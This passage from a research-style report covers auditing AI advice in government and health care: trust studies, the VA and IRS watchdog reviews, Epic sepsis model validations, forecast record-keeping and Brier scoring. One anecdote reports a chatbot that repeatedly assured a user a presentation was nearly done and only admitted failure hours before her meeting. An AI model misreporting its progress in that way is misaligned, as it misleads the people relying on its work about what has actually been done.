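Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised that cascades are also fragile, because they are based on little information. In this example, three published trials with bad results would outweigh the two good ones that started the cascade. One department that scores its old forecasts and publishes the results could therefore change the minds of many other departments, provided those departments know how little evidence they had before.

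### Distrust can persist too

An official who stops using a system also stops learning about it. Jerker Denrell and James March developed this point in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), and Denrell later applied it to people's impressions of each other. Someone whose first experiences are unluckily bad avoids the person or product and never finds out that her impression was wrong, whereas someone whose first experiences are unluckily good keeps going back, and further experience corrects her. Opinions formed this way are therefore too negative on average.

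Suppose 100 offices each try an AI system that is right 70% of the time, check its first three answers, and abandon it if at least two are wrong. About 22 offices will abandon it. They may keep calling it unreliable for years, because once they stop using it they get no new evidence of their own about its accuracy.

Denrell's result assumes that people who keep using something find out how good it is. Without outcome feedback, they don't find out, so nothing corrects excessive trust either. Two units in the same ministry could then hold opposite opinions of the same system indefinitely, because neither the unit that uses it nor the one that rejected it sees results that would change its opinion. An audit that scores only the advice officials followed would miss any good advice that the second unit turned down.

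### Trust over weeks and years

If use by itself built trust, field studies should find trust rising with time. Their results are mixed.

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports on an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, at North Carolina's Department of Transportation. It analyses the responses of 124 employees who were surveyed both before and after the pilot. Their average trust hardly changed, from 3.20 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. Their rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62, a statistically significant drop, but they were as willing to use it as before.

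Many employees' attitudes changed in ways these averages don't show. Shoghli and colleagues sorted employees into three groups by their initial attitudes. Of the 19 most enthusiastic, 68% had moved to a less enthusiastic group by the end, while 40% of the 35 sceptics had become cautiously positive. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give unusually high or low ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to experience with Copilot.

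Employees also became less concerned about accuracy during the pilot, although the surveys did not measure Copilot's accuracy. They may have learned that it was good enough for drafting emails and summarising meetings, which was most of what the department encouraged them to use it for. They may also have grown used to it.

Programming students had clearer evidence of errors. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, studied 71 students at the University of California, San Diego, who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. The students then spent ten days adding a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. Afterward, 39% reported higher trust and 37% reported lower trust.

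Longer use therefore lowered trust for many students, including 40% of those whose trust had risen after the lecture. More than half of the students who lost trust mentioned incorrect code. But the average rating for overall trust rose slightly across the three surveys, from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5. Experience seems mainly to have raised some students' trust and lowered others', depending on what they saw. Code can be tested fairly quickly, for example by checking whether a menu item opens the right file, but most policy advice has no equivalent test.

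The longest experience comes from logistics, where Kahr, Rooks and colleagues interviewed experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction (*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, 2025). The experts came to trust the system over time, even though they could clearly describe its flaws. This is the best field evidence that trust in AI can grow with use, but it relies on people's memories and on those who were still working with the system.

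The same experts said that the system's inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve it had disrupted their trust, because the changes made it harder to understand and control. An institution that corrects its system after every audit could disrupt trust in the same way. The experts also overrode some correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, so an override does not necessarily mean that someone distrusted the advice or thought it was wrong.

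None of these three groups was in the situation most relevant to the loop, where people use advice for a long time and almost never learn the outcome. Copilot users could read their drafts, students could run their code, and logistics planners presumably heard when a delivery went wrong. The studies are evidence against the idea that trust always grows with familiarity, but they aren't enough to determine whether trust in a ministry's ten-year forecasts grows, falls or stays level.

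### Reasons for use that have little to do with accuracy

People may also trust a system because of where they find it. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was introducing AI to answer staff questions about human resources. Some employees seemed to believe the answers because they came from an official company platform. One interviewee said people "innately trust things internally" and thought they trusted AI too much.

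The company did not accept responsibility. Another interviewee, who helped manage the system, described telling users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." An employee could take the company's approval as a sign that someone had checked the answers, while the company expected her to check them herself. If the same happened in a ministry, managers might then take an employee's silence as evidence that the answers were right.

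Of the 25 employees Ali and colleagues surveyed, 13 said they never or rarely clicked on the sources behind an AI answer. Some had no need to, perhaps because the question was trivial. When an answer was poor, 19 said they would rephrase the question. Rephrasing is often sensible, but it means the employee fixes the failure and nobody else hears about it.

The study also found that employees checked the AI's answers carefully, comparing them with the old search system, which was still running, and asking colleagues about important matters. Some quickly gave up on the AI after wrong or irrelevant answers. The study can identify these habits, but 25 survey responses and ten interviews are not enough to estimate how common they are in the company. The findings do suggest that closing the old system would be risky, because employees would lose one of their ways of detecting mistakes.

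People can keep using AI even when they know about its mistakes. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. They conclude that reliable performance "was not required for repeat use". One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. She was repeatedly assured that the work was nearly done, then learned from the chatbot ten hours before the meeting that it had failed. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life.

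A medical student caught a chatbot inventing a figure in its investment advice. He was frustrated but no more cautious afterwards, explaining that "it isn't supposed to be reliable". His use of the chatbot didn't depend on trust. An institution could likewise widen its use of a system that few of its staff trust, as long as the system saves time.

Several participants described this as a calculation in which the benefits outweighed a small chance of error with limited consequences. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it requires estimating how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Someone who never learns the outcomes has to guess both. Beacock and colleagues, whose research Google funded, recruited people who already used chatbots daily, so the study excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad experience.

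### Whether people stop doing the work themselves

The weakest part of the loop is the claim that people do less independent work and so find errors harder to notice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that long-term studies, including the one on logistics, have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately but not whether they can still reason well without it.

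A rule that requires human review does not guarantee that the review will stay careful. The North Carolina pilot required a person to review all AI output before use. De Jong warns that people may get used to prompts that ask them to think critically, just as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings on a screen. Reviews could similarly become quicker and less thorough over the years, even if the rule stays the same, although nobody has yet shown this happening in a ministry.

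*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the final survey, participants answered 95% of the easiest mathematical problems correctly but only 48% of the hardest. On the hardest, their belief that the answers were right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

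This looks like the loop, with rising use and excessive confidence, but the evidence is weak. Each survey had 21 to 36 participants, who were not all the same from one survey to the next. There was no comparison group, and AI use was rising almost everywhere at the time. Only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether an answer was correct, so the figures for belief and accuracy may describe partly different groups.

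*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why checking might decline. It defines trust as checking less often and assumes that each check is a burden to the user. One type of user checks the developer's product every time until it has been safe a set number of times in a row, then checks only occasionally. If three safe results in a row are enough and she then checks with a probability of 10%, she makes about 13 checks in 100 rounds instead of 100.

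Users in the model copy successful strategies, and developers choose between safe and unsafe products. The population settles into one of three states: users avoid AI because it is unsafe, use it widely although it is unsafe, or use it widely when it is safe. The third state requires penalties for unsafe products that exceed the extra cost of safety, and checks that are easy enough for users to keep making some of them.

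A check in the model always reveals whether the product is safe, whereas a ministry that checks a ten-year forecast today can inspect the assumptions but can't learn the outcome. Developers in the model also keep the same strategy with a user throughout, so a few good results are a reliable guide to the future. A real supplier can replace its AI system after winning a department's trust, and a department that checks one case in ten would take ten cases on average to reach its first check of the new system. The model shows how saving effort on checks can help unsafe systems spread, but real institutions may face a harder problem.

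### Why usage figures and reported benefits are not outcome feedback

Managers nearly always have figures on how much a system is used, but rarely on how accurate it is. A dashboard might show that 80% of staff used the system last month and that most of them found it helpful, but neither number depends on whether the advice was right.

Usage can even rise because of errors. If employees respond to a poor answer by rephrasing the question, as most respondents to Ali and colleagues' survey said they would, each failure adds at least one query to the total. Usage figures also underrepresent people the system doesn't work for. One interviewee at the same company said that on-site workers sometimes had no laptop, and another said that blue-collar workers had less contact with human resources and might not know what to ask. Heavy use by office staff made the system look widely adopted, even though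 these workers hardly appeared in the logs.

People can also be wrong when asked how much a system helps them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

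Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed (95% confidence interval, about 2% to 39%).

These developers knew whether their code ran and whether their colleagues accepted it, and they could have timed themselves. But none of them could see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Any claim that AI helps depends on that comparison, which people have to imagine unless someone organises a trial. Likewise, an official who says that an AI system improves her forecasts is comparing them with what she imagines she would have forecast without it.

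The 19% slowdown is not a good estimate for current tools. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up by more than these estimates, because there was a new problem with the trial.

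Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The experiment was therefore likely to be missing the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR concluded that the data were no longer reliable and began redesigning the experiment.

This is also some of the most direct evidence that people become unwilling to work without AI. They may have a good reason, since the tools had improved, but their unwillingness hinders measurement just as much as if the tools had not. A ministry that wants to compare its analysts with an AI system in three years will need analysts who still make their own forecasts, so it has to reserve some forecasting for people working without AI before everyone has switched.

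## Finding out whether wrong advice would be noticed, and keeping records that allow it

An audit can begin before any outcomes are known. The auditor picks one error that the AI system has made, or could easily make, and works out who would learn of it, when, and how that person would know it came from an AI system.

Suppose an AI system estimates that replacing the boilers in a group of schools will cost £40 million, but leaves out £6 million for a stronger electricity supply. An official copies the figure into a funding request in October 2026. The programme manager discovers the extra cost in spring 2028, when the electricity company sends its quote. By then the official has changed jobs, the funding request does not mention AI, and the manager reports the £6 million as "additional works". If the system left out the same item in thirty other programmes, their managers will each report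 additional works, and none will suspect a common cause.

The people who judge an AI system learn of an error only if someone notices it and traces it to the system. If managers notice 80% of the system's errors but trace only 5% of those back to it, the people who judge it will learn of just 4%.

Several kinds of error are worth tracing, such as an absurd figure, a small omission, and a forecast about a programme that the ministry then rejected. If a manager says the finance team would notice the omission, the trace isn't finished until someone in that team can explain how.

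### Clinical notes at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health service for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work with patient information. In January 2026, the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of such tools. Its memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (VA OIG, 2026), said that the health service therefore could not have a feedback loop or detect patterns of error. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA OIG, 2026), followed in June.

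Suppose a chat tool summarises a patient's history but leaves out a drug allergy, and a clinician pastes the summary into the patient's record. Four months later, another doctor relies on the summary and prescribes the drug, and the patient has a reaction. The hospital would notice the reaction at once, and a patient safety manager would file a report, probably as a medication error. But VA has no way to identify records that staff created with AI, and its reporting system had no category for AI, so investigators would probably never trace the error to the chat tool.

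The inspectors searched that reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, for mentions of AI and found none. The tools may never have harmed anyone, or they may have contributed to many incidents that staff classified by what happened to the patient, without identifying the part AI played.

The review therefore found that VA could not detect harm from the tools, but it did not measure how much harm they cause. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, but their published method includes no check of AI-written notes for errors. They cite an outside study of AI-written clinical documents that found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Nobody can use these figures to produce an estimate for VA, because its staff write their own prompts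 and the department does not know how many clinical notes the tools produce.

VA could count interest in the tools, but not their clinical use. Two internal discussion sites about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days, though some people may have used both. Staff had also shared 135 prompts through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

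VA oversees Ambient AI Scribe much more closely than the chat tools. The scribe, which VA is piloting, listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. VA classes it as "high-impact", a federal category that includes AI that can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights. VA therefore has to test the scribe before use, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance and collect feedback from users. VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of these duties applied to them, even though most of the clinical prompts asked for much the same kind of text.

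VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for how they used them. Federal policy partly supported their position, because it directs agencies to remove needless obstacles to AI, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. VA OIG called the search-engine comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to web pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record, without a link that a later reader could follow to check it.

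The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of the health service:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chat tools.
3. Make AI risks part of the existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report incidents involving AI.

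He agreed with the second and third, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. The VA OIG web page for the review still listed them all as open in July 2026. The health service also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, which should help when the person filing the report knows that AI played a part. In the allergy example nobody would know, and none of the three recommendations explicitly requires staff or software to label AI-written text. In its reply, the health service promises "transparency mechanisms", which might include labels.

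### Undocumented checks at the tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is better placed to learn from errors because it often finds out how its choices turned out. If an AI model picks a tax return for examination and the examiner finds nothing wrong, the IRS has outcome feedback on that choice. An earlier audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended a plan to measure whether the models that select returns deliver the expected benefits, and to correct them if they drift. According to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*, TIGTA also wanted the IRS to use examination results to monitor the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. Those results cover only the returns the IRS chose to examine, which is one reason tax agencies also audit some returns at random.

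In 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS decide which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reports, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older federal guidance. Only one of the five had documents describing how staff had tested the data. The teams said they had checked the data for all five and judged it suitable. TIGTA found that documents were missing but did not show that the data was bad or that the models had picked the wrong cases, so the teams may have been right.

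But undocumented checks are little use to an auditor. If one of the models started picking too many honest taxpayers, she would want to know whether the data had changed since the original check, and she couldn't find out if nobody had written down what that check covered. She would have particular reason to ask here, because all five models get their data from a warehouse that the IRS, on its internal page about it, advises staff not to rely on in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

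Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk but had not made it a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data checks in July 2026 and would complete the impact assessments by November.

Another TIGTA review, in June 2026, examined IRS chatbots. The agency had collected performance data, but the data were too unreliable to establish whether the chatbots worked well (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). TIGTA told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat applications for tax collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

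An auditor can't trace errors to a system she doesn't know about, so she also needs a complete list of the AI systems in use. The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the later list was still incomplete. By December 2025 the list had grown to 225. The US Department of Agriculture relies on its offices to report their own uses once a year. Its inspector general warned that this can create "a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

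### A sepsis model that researchers could check against outcomes

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Nobody had published an independent validation when researchers at the University of Michigan decided to test it, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

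*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a retrospective audit, which compares advice already given with what later happened. The audit covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the researchers' university hospital in 2018 and 2019. The researchers could match each patient's scores to what happened during the stay and tell whether a score came before or after a clinician had acted.

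Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

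The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, detecting about 900 of roughly 2,700 cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, which left about 6,500 false alarms.

A doctor on one ward could hardly have worked this out. She would find about one real case for every eight alerts she answered, which might seem acceptable for an early warning. The missed cases were even harder to count because they had no alerts. The researchers could count them because the hospital had kept the low scores as well as the high ones.

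Part of the gap between the two AUC figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Epic objected that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Pew, describing the same study, reports that the model picked up 7% of patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Since 183 is about 7% of all 2,700 cases, Epic and Pew were probably describing the same patients. A hospital would have to decide whether finding them was worth thousands of false alarms, and it could do so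 only because the records showed when doctors had acted on their own.

A later study of the model made the timing problem clearer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If these figures are AUCs, as they appear to be, the last is barely better than chance. The researchers thought some of the model's data might reflect doctors' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, for example, so a high score could partly mean that a doctor had already started treatment.

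These results are now out of date, and they varied between hospitals even at the time. Outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022 with a newer definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper can't have prompted that work.

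Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores that staff did not see, so the two could be compared directly. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. At an alert level that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

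According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 others were still using the original.

### What to record about each piece of advice

The hypothetical ministry with 200 forecasts a year can fill in a record whenever an official requests a forecast, so that it can later match the advice to the outcome. The table shows one such record, for a flood-barrier programme.

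| What to record | Entry for the flood-barrier programme | What the ministry can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will the programme cost more than £88 million, which is 10% above the £80 million budget approved on 3 March 2026? | Know which event the forecast was about |
| Probability or range | 40% | Check whether events given 40% happen about 40% of the time |
| Date by which it settles | 30 September 2029 | Say when a forecast that has not come true was wrong |
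| Rule for settling it | Use the final cost in the audited accounts and ignore later changes to the budget. If the ministry cancels the programme, mark the forecast void and keep it on file. | Settle every forecast in the same way |
| Model version and prompt | The supplier's version number, any local settings, the full prompt and the attached documents | Tell which system made an error, or try to reproduce it |
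| The official's own judgement | 25%, entered on 12 October 2026 before she saw the forecast | Find out whether the AI improved on her judgement |
| Decision taken | Approved on 2 November 2026, with cost reviews every three months | Consider whether the ministry's response changed the outcome |
| Serial number | 117 for 2026, assigned automatically when she made the request | Find out whether any forecasts are missing |

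The ministry has to choose in advance which budget counts. If it raises the flood-barrier budget to £90 million in 2027 and the final cost is £91 million, the programme is 14% over the original budget but only 1% over the revised one. An official who likes the system could choose whichever figure makes the forecast look better, perhaps without realising it. In the sepsis case, Epic and the Michigan team used different definitions, both defensible, and the choice affected how good the model looked.

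A cost estimate needs a range and the probability that the cost will fall within it, such as "an 80% chance that the cost will be between £76 million and £95 million". A word such as "considerable" is too vague to score.

If its records omit the model version, the ministry could mix the results of two different systems. Suppose last year's version gave 100 programmes a 20% chance of overspending, and this year's version gave another 100 the same chance. Twenty of the first group overspend, and 40 of the second. The old version was sound and the current one gives half the true risk, but an auditor who can't separate them sees 60 overruns in 200 forecasts, or 30%, and concludes that a single system somewhat underestimates risk.

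Recording the supplier's version number may not be enough. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study used version 2, but each had adjusted it to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A ministry that supplies its own documents or instructions to a model should record changes to those too.

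Officials will probably resist writing down their own judgement before they see the system's, because it takes effort and can prove embarrassing. But if the flood-barrier official sees the system's 40% and then reports 35%, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the system all along or moved from 25%. She may not remember her first view accurately if asked afterwards. If recording 200 judgements a year is too much work, she and her colleagues could do it for 40 forecasts chosen at random. Existing records of earlier decisions can sometimes be used instead. None of the sepsis studies needed doctors to write down a probability, because the time of a blood test or antibiotic order roughly indicated when they began to suspect sepsis. A ministry might similarly use the figure in an early draft of the budget.

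The record must also include every forecast, because people remember some forecasts more readily than others. Suppose the system gives each of 100 programmes a 40% risk of overspending, and 40 overspend, matching the forecast. Nobody kept a list, so an auditor asks officials which forecasts they remember. They recall 30 of the 40 programmes that overspent, because those caused trouble, but only 15 of the 60 that did not. The auditor finds 30 overruns among 45 forecasts, or 67%, and wrongly reports that the system badly underestimates risk. A bigger survey with the same pattern of forgetting would give the same result.

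People can also leave out forecasts on purpose. An official who wants a programme approved might ask the system three times, get 40%, 35% and 20%, and put only the 20% in her submission. If the software saves all three and marks the one she used, an auditor can score the system on all its forecasts and separately check whether officials tend to pick the lowest figure. For the same reason, nobody should be able to delete or overwrite an entry. An official who finds a mistake in the question or the budget figure can add a dated correction, so whoever settles the forecast in 2029 can still see the original wording.

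## Scoring past probability forecasts

Suppose the hypothetical ministry's 200 programmes have all finished and closed their accounts. The AI system gave 100 of them a 20% chance of exceeding their budgets by more than 10%, and 35 did. It gave the other 100 a 40% chance, and 55 did. The system underestimated the risk in both groups, but it was right about which group was riskier. An audit should measure the size of such errors separately from the system's ability to tell risky programmes from safe ones, because a ministry can adjust forecasts that are consistently too low but can do little with forecasts that don't distinguish between programmes.

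The auditor's work has six steps:

1. Collect every forecast from the period, including those that nobody acted on.
2. Turn verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers, using a rule chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes.
3. Have people who cannot see the forecasts record what happened.
4. Calculate the score.
5. Compare it with the score for always stating the base rate, which is the share of all comparable cases in which the event happens.
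6. Look for errors concentrated in particular subjects, time horizons or authors. With AI advice, the "author" is the model version, and perhaps also the office that wrote the prompt.

### The Brier score

The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A 20% forecast that a programme will overrun scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

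The ministry's 20% forecasts produced 35 scores of 0.64 and 65 of 0.04, an average of 0.25. Its 40% forecasts produced 55 scores of 0.36 and 45 of 0.16, an average of 0.27. Over all 200 forecasts, the system's Brier score is therefore 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

Some researchers add up the squared differences for both possible answers, "yes" and "no", which doubles the score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives an example in which a 75% forecast of something that then happened scores 0.125. On the scale used here, it would score 0.0625. Anyone comparing a ministry's score with a published one should check that both use the same scale.

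Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that analysts can't expect to improve their Brier scores by misreporting what they believe. If an analyst thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability q, her expected score is 0.21 + (q − 0.3)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 30%. Counting how many forecasts were on the right side of 50% would not reward honesty in this way, and it would treat the ministry's 20% and 40% forecasts as identical.

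### How a system can rank programmes correctly and still lose to a constant

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination, also called "resolution", is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions.

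In the ministry's case, 90 of the 200 programmes overran, so the base rate is 45% and the uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. A calibration table gives the other two parts.

| Stated probability | Programmes | Expected overruns | Actual overruns | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 35 | (0.20 − 0.35)² = 0.0225 | (0.35 − 0.45)² = 0.01 |
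| 40% | 100 | 40 | 55 | (0.40 − 0.55)² = 0.0225 | (0.55 − 0.45)² = 0.01 |

The score is therefore 0.0225 − 0.01 + 0.2475 = 0.26. Someone who said 45% for every programme would have no calibration error and no discrimination, and would score 0.2475. The system scores worse than this constant forecast because its poor calibration adds more to the score than its correct ranking subtracts.

The area under the curve (AUC), which researchers used to test the sepsis model, depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so it would not reveal this fault. The ministry's system has an AUC of 0.60 and would have the same AUC if it had given the two groups 2% and 4%.

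Comparing the system with a constant 45% is slightly unfair, since nobody knew that base rate in advance. If 30% of programmes had overrun in earlier years, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.27, which is worse than the system's score. If the earlier rate had been 40%, a constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the system's. The auditor should therefore also compare the system with the base rate that was available when it made the forecasts. If officials recorded their own judgements before seeing the system's, the auditor can also score those on the same programmes.

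The split is exact only when every forecast in a group gives the same probability. If a system gives 18%, 21% and 23%, the auditor has to group nearby values, which leaves a remainder that is usually small.

### How many forecasts an audit needs

If the system's probabilities were sound, the ministry would expect 60 overruns, with a standard deviation of 6.3, the square root of (100 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (100 × 0.4 × 0.6). The actual count of 90 is almost five standard deviations higher, so bad luck is not a believable explanation.

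Suppose the auditor had only 20 forecasts, ten at each probability. The same error rate would produce 9 overruns against an expected 6, with a standard deviation of 2. A sound system would produce 9 or more about 11% of the time. That result would be a good reason to collect more forecasts, but it would not show that the system was at fault.

These calculations assume that programmes overrun independently, which they often don't. A jump in steel prices can push dozens of building projects over budget in the same year. A correlation of only 0.02 between any two programmes' outcomes would raise the standard deviation for 200 programmes from 6.3 to about 14, so the 90 overruns would be only about two standard deviations above the expected number. Forecasts spread over several years are better evidence than the same number of forecasts from one bad year.

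Small groups can also produce false alarms when the auditor looks for errors by subject. Suppose she divides the 200 forecasts into ten subjects, each with ten forecasts at 20% and ten at 40%. Even if the system were sound, at least one subject would have nine or more overruns about two times in three. She can guard against this by choosing the groups before she sees the results, or by checking a suspicious group again on the next year's forecasts.

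A large enough error will still stand out. Suppose 60 of the programmes were digital, half with 20% forecasts and half with 40%, and 40 of them overran. The ministry would have expected 18 overruns, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The other 140 programmes would have had 50 overruns against an expected 42, which could easily be chance. Most of the system's error would come from digital programmes, and the ministry could ask what the system leaves out when it assesses them.

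### Turning words into numbers

Many forecasts express probabilities in words, but an auditor needs numbers to score them. Some intelligence units assign each phrase a fixed probability. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, explained in the magazine Policy Options that one Canadian unit defined "very unlikely" as 10% and "almost certain" as 90%. Analysts recorded the numbers internally, but the unit left them out of the reports it sent to readers.

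Other scales give different values. US intelligence estimates have used seven standard phrases spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If each stands for the middle of its range, as Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest, "very unlikely" means about 21% and "likely" about 65%. Readers' interpretations vary even more. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%.

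The choice of scale can reverse an audit's finding. Suppose an office calls 100 events "very unlikely" and 15 of them happen. On the Canadian scale, the office underestimated the risk, but on the evenly spaced scale it overestimated it. The auditor should use the scale the forecasters were using. A ministry using an AI system can avoid the problem by asking it for a number beside every such phrase.

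Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers interpreted the verbal terms in their own way. An audit that uses the office's scale scores the forecasts as the office meant them, and they may be less accurate as understood by a minister who read only the words.

If the forecasters had no scale, the auditor can ask several readers what probability the text implies and average their answers. Lehner and colleagues did this for 14 published documents, telling readers to go by the document and ignore their own beliefs, which may be difficult. In a later study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), five analysts gave their own forecast on each question before inferring the report's. Mandel reanalysed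 the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019) and found a correlation of 0.52 between the analysts' own forecasts and the ones they inferred.

Some correlation between readers' own forecasts and their interpretation of a report is natural, because sensible readers and sensible reports often agree. But asking readers for their forecasts first made those forecasts more likely to affect their interpretation. An auditor can at least skip that step. Mandel suggests asking analysts or their readers directly which number best matches each term, or using the midpoint of an official range.

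### Recording outcomes without seeing the forecasts

A rater who knows that the system gave an event a 90% chance may decide a doubtful case in the system's favour, or against it if she dislikes the system. Lehner and colleagues prevented this by rewriting each forecast as a plain statement in the past tense, with no sign of whether the event had been forecast as likely. Raters who had not seen the original documents then researched what had happened. They could answer that the event had or had not occurred, that they leaned one way, or that they did not know.

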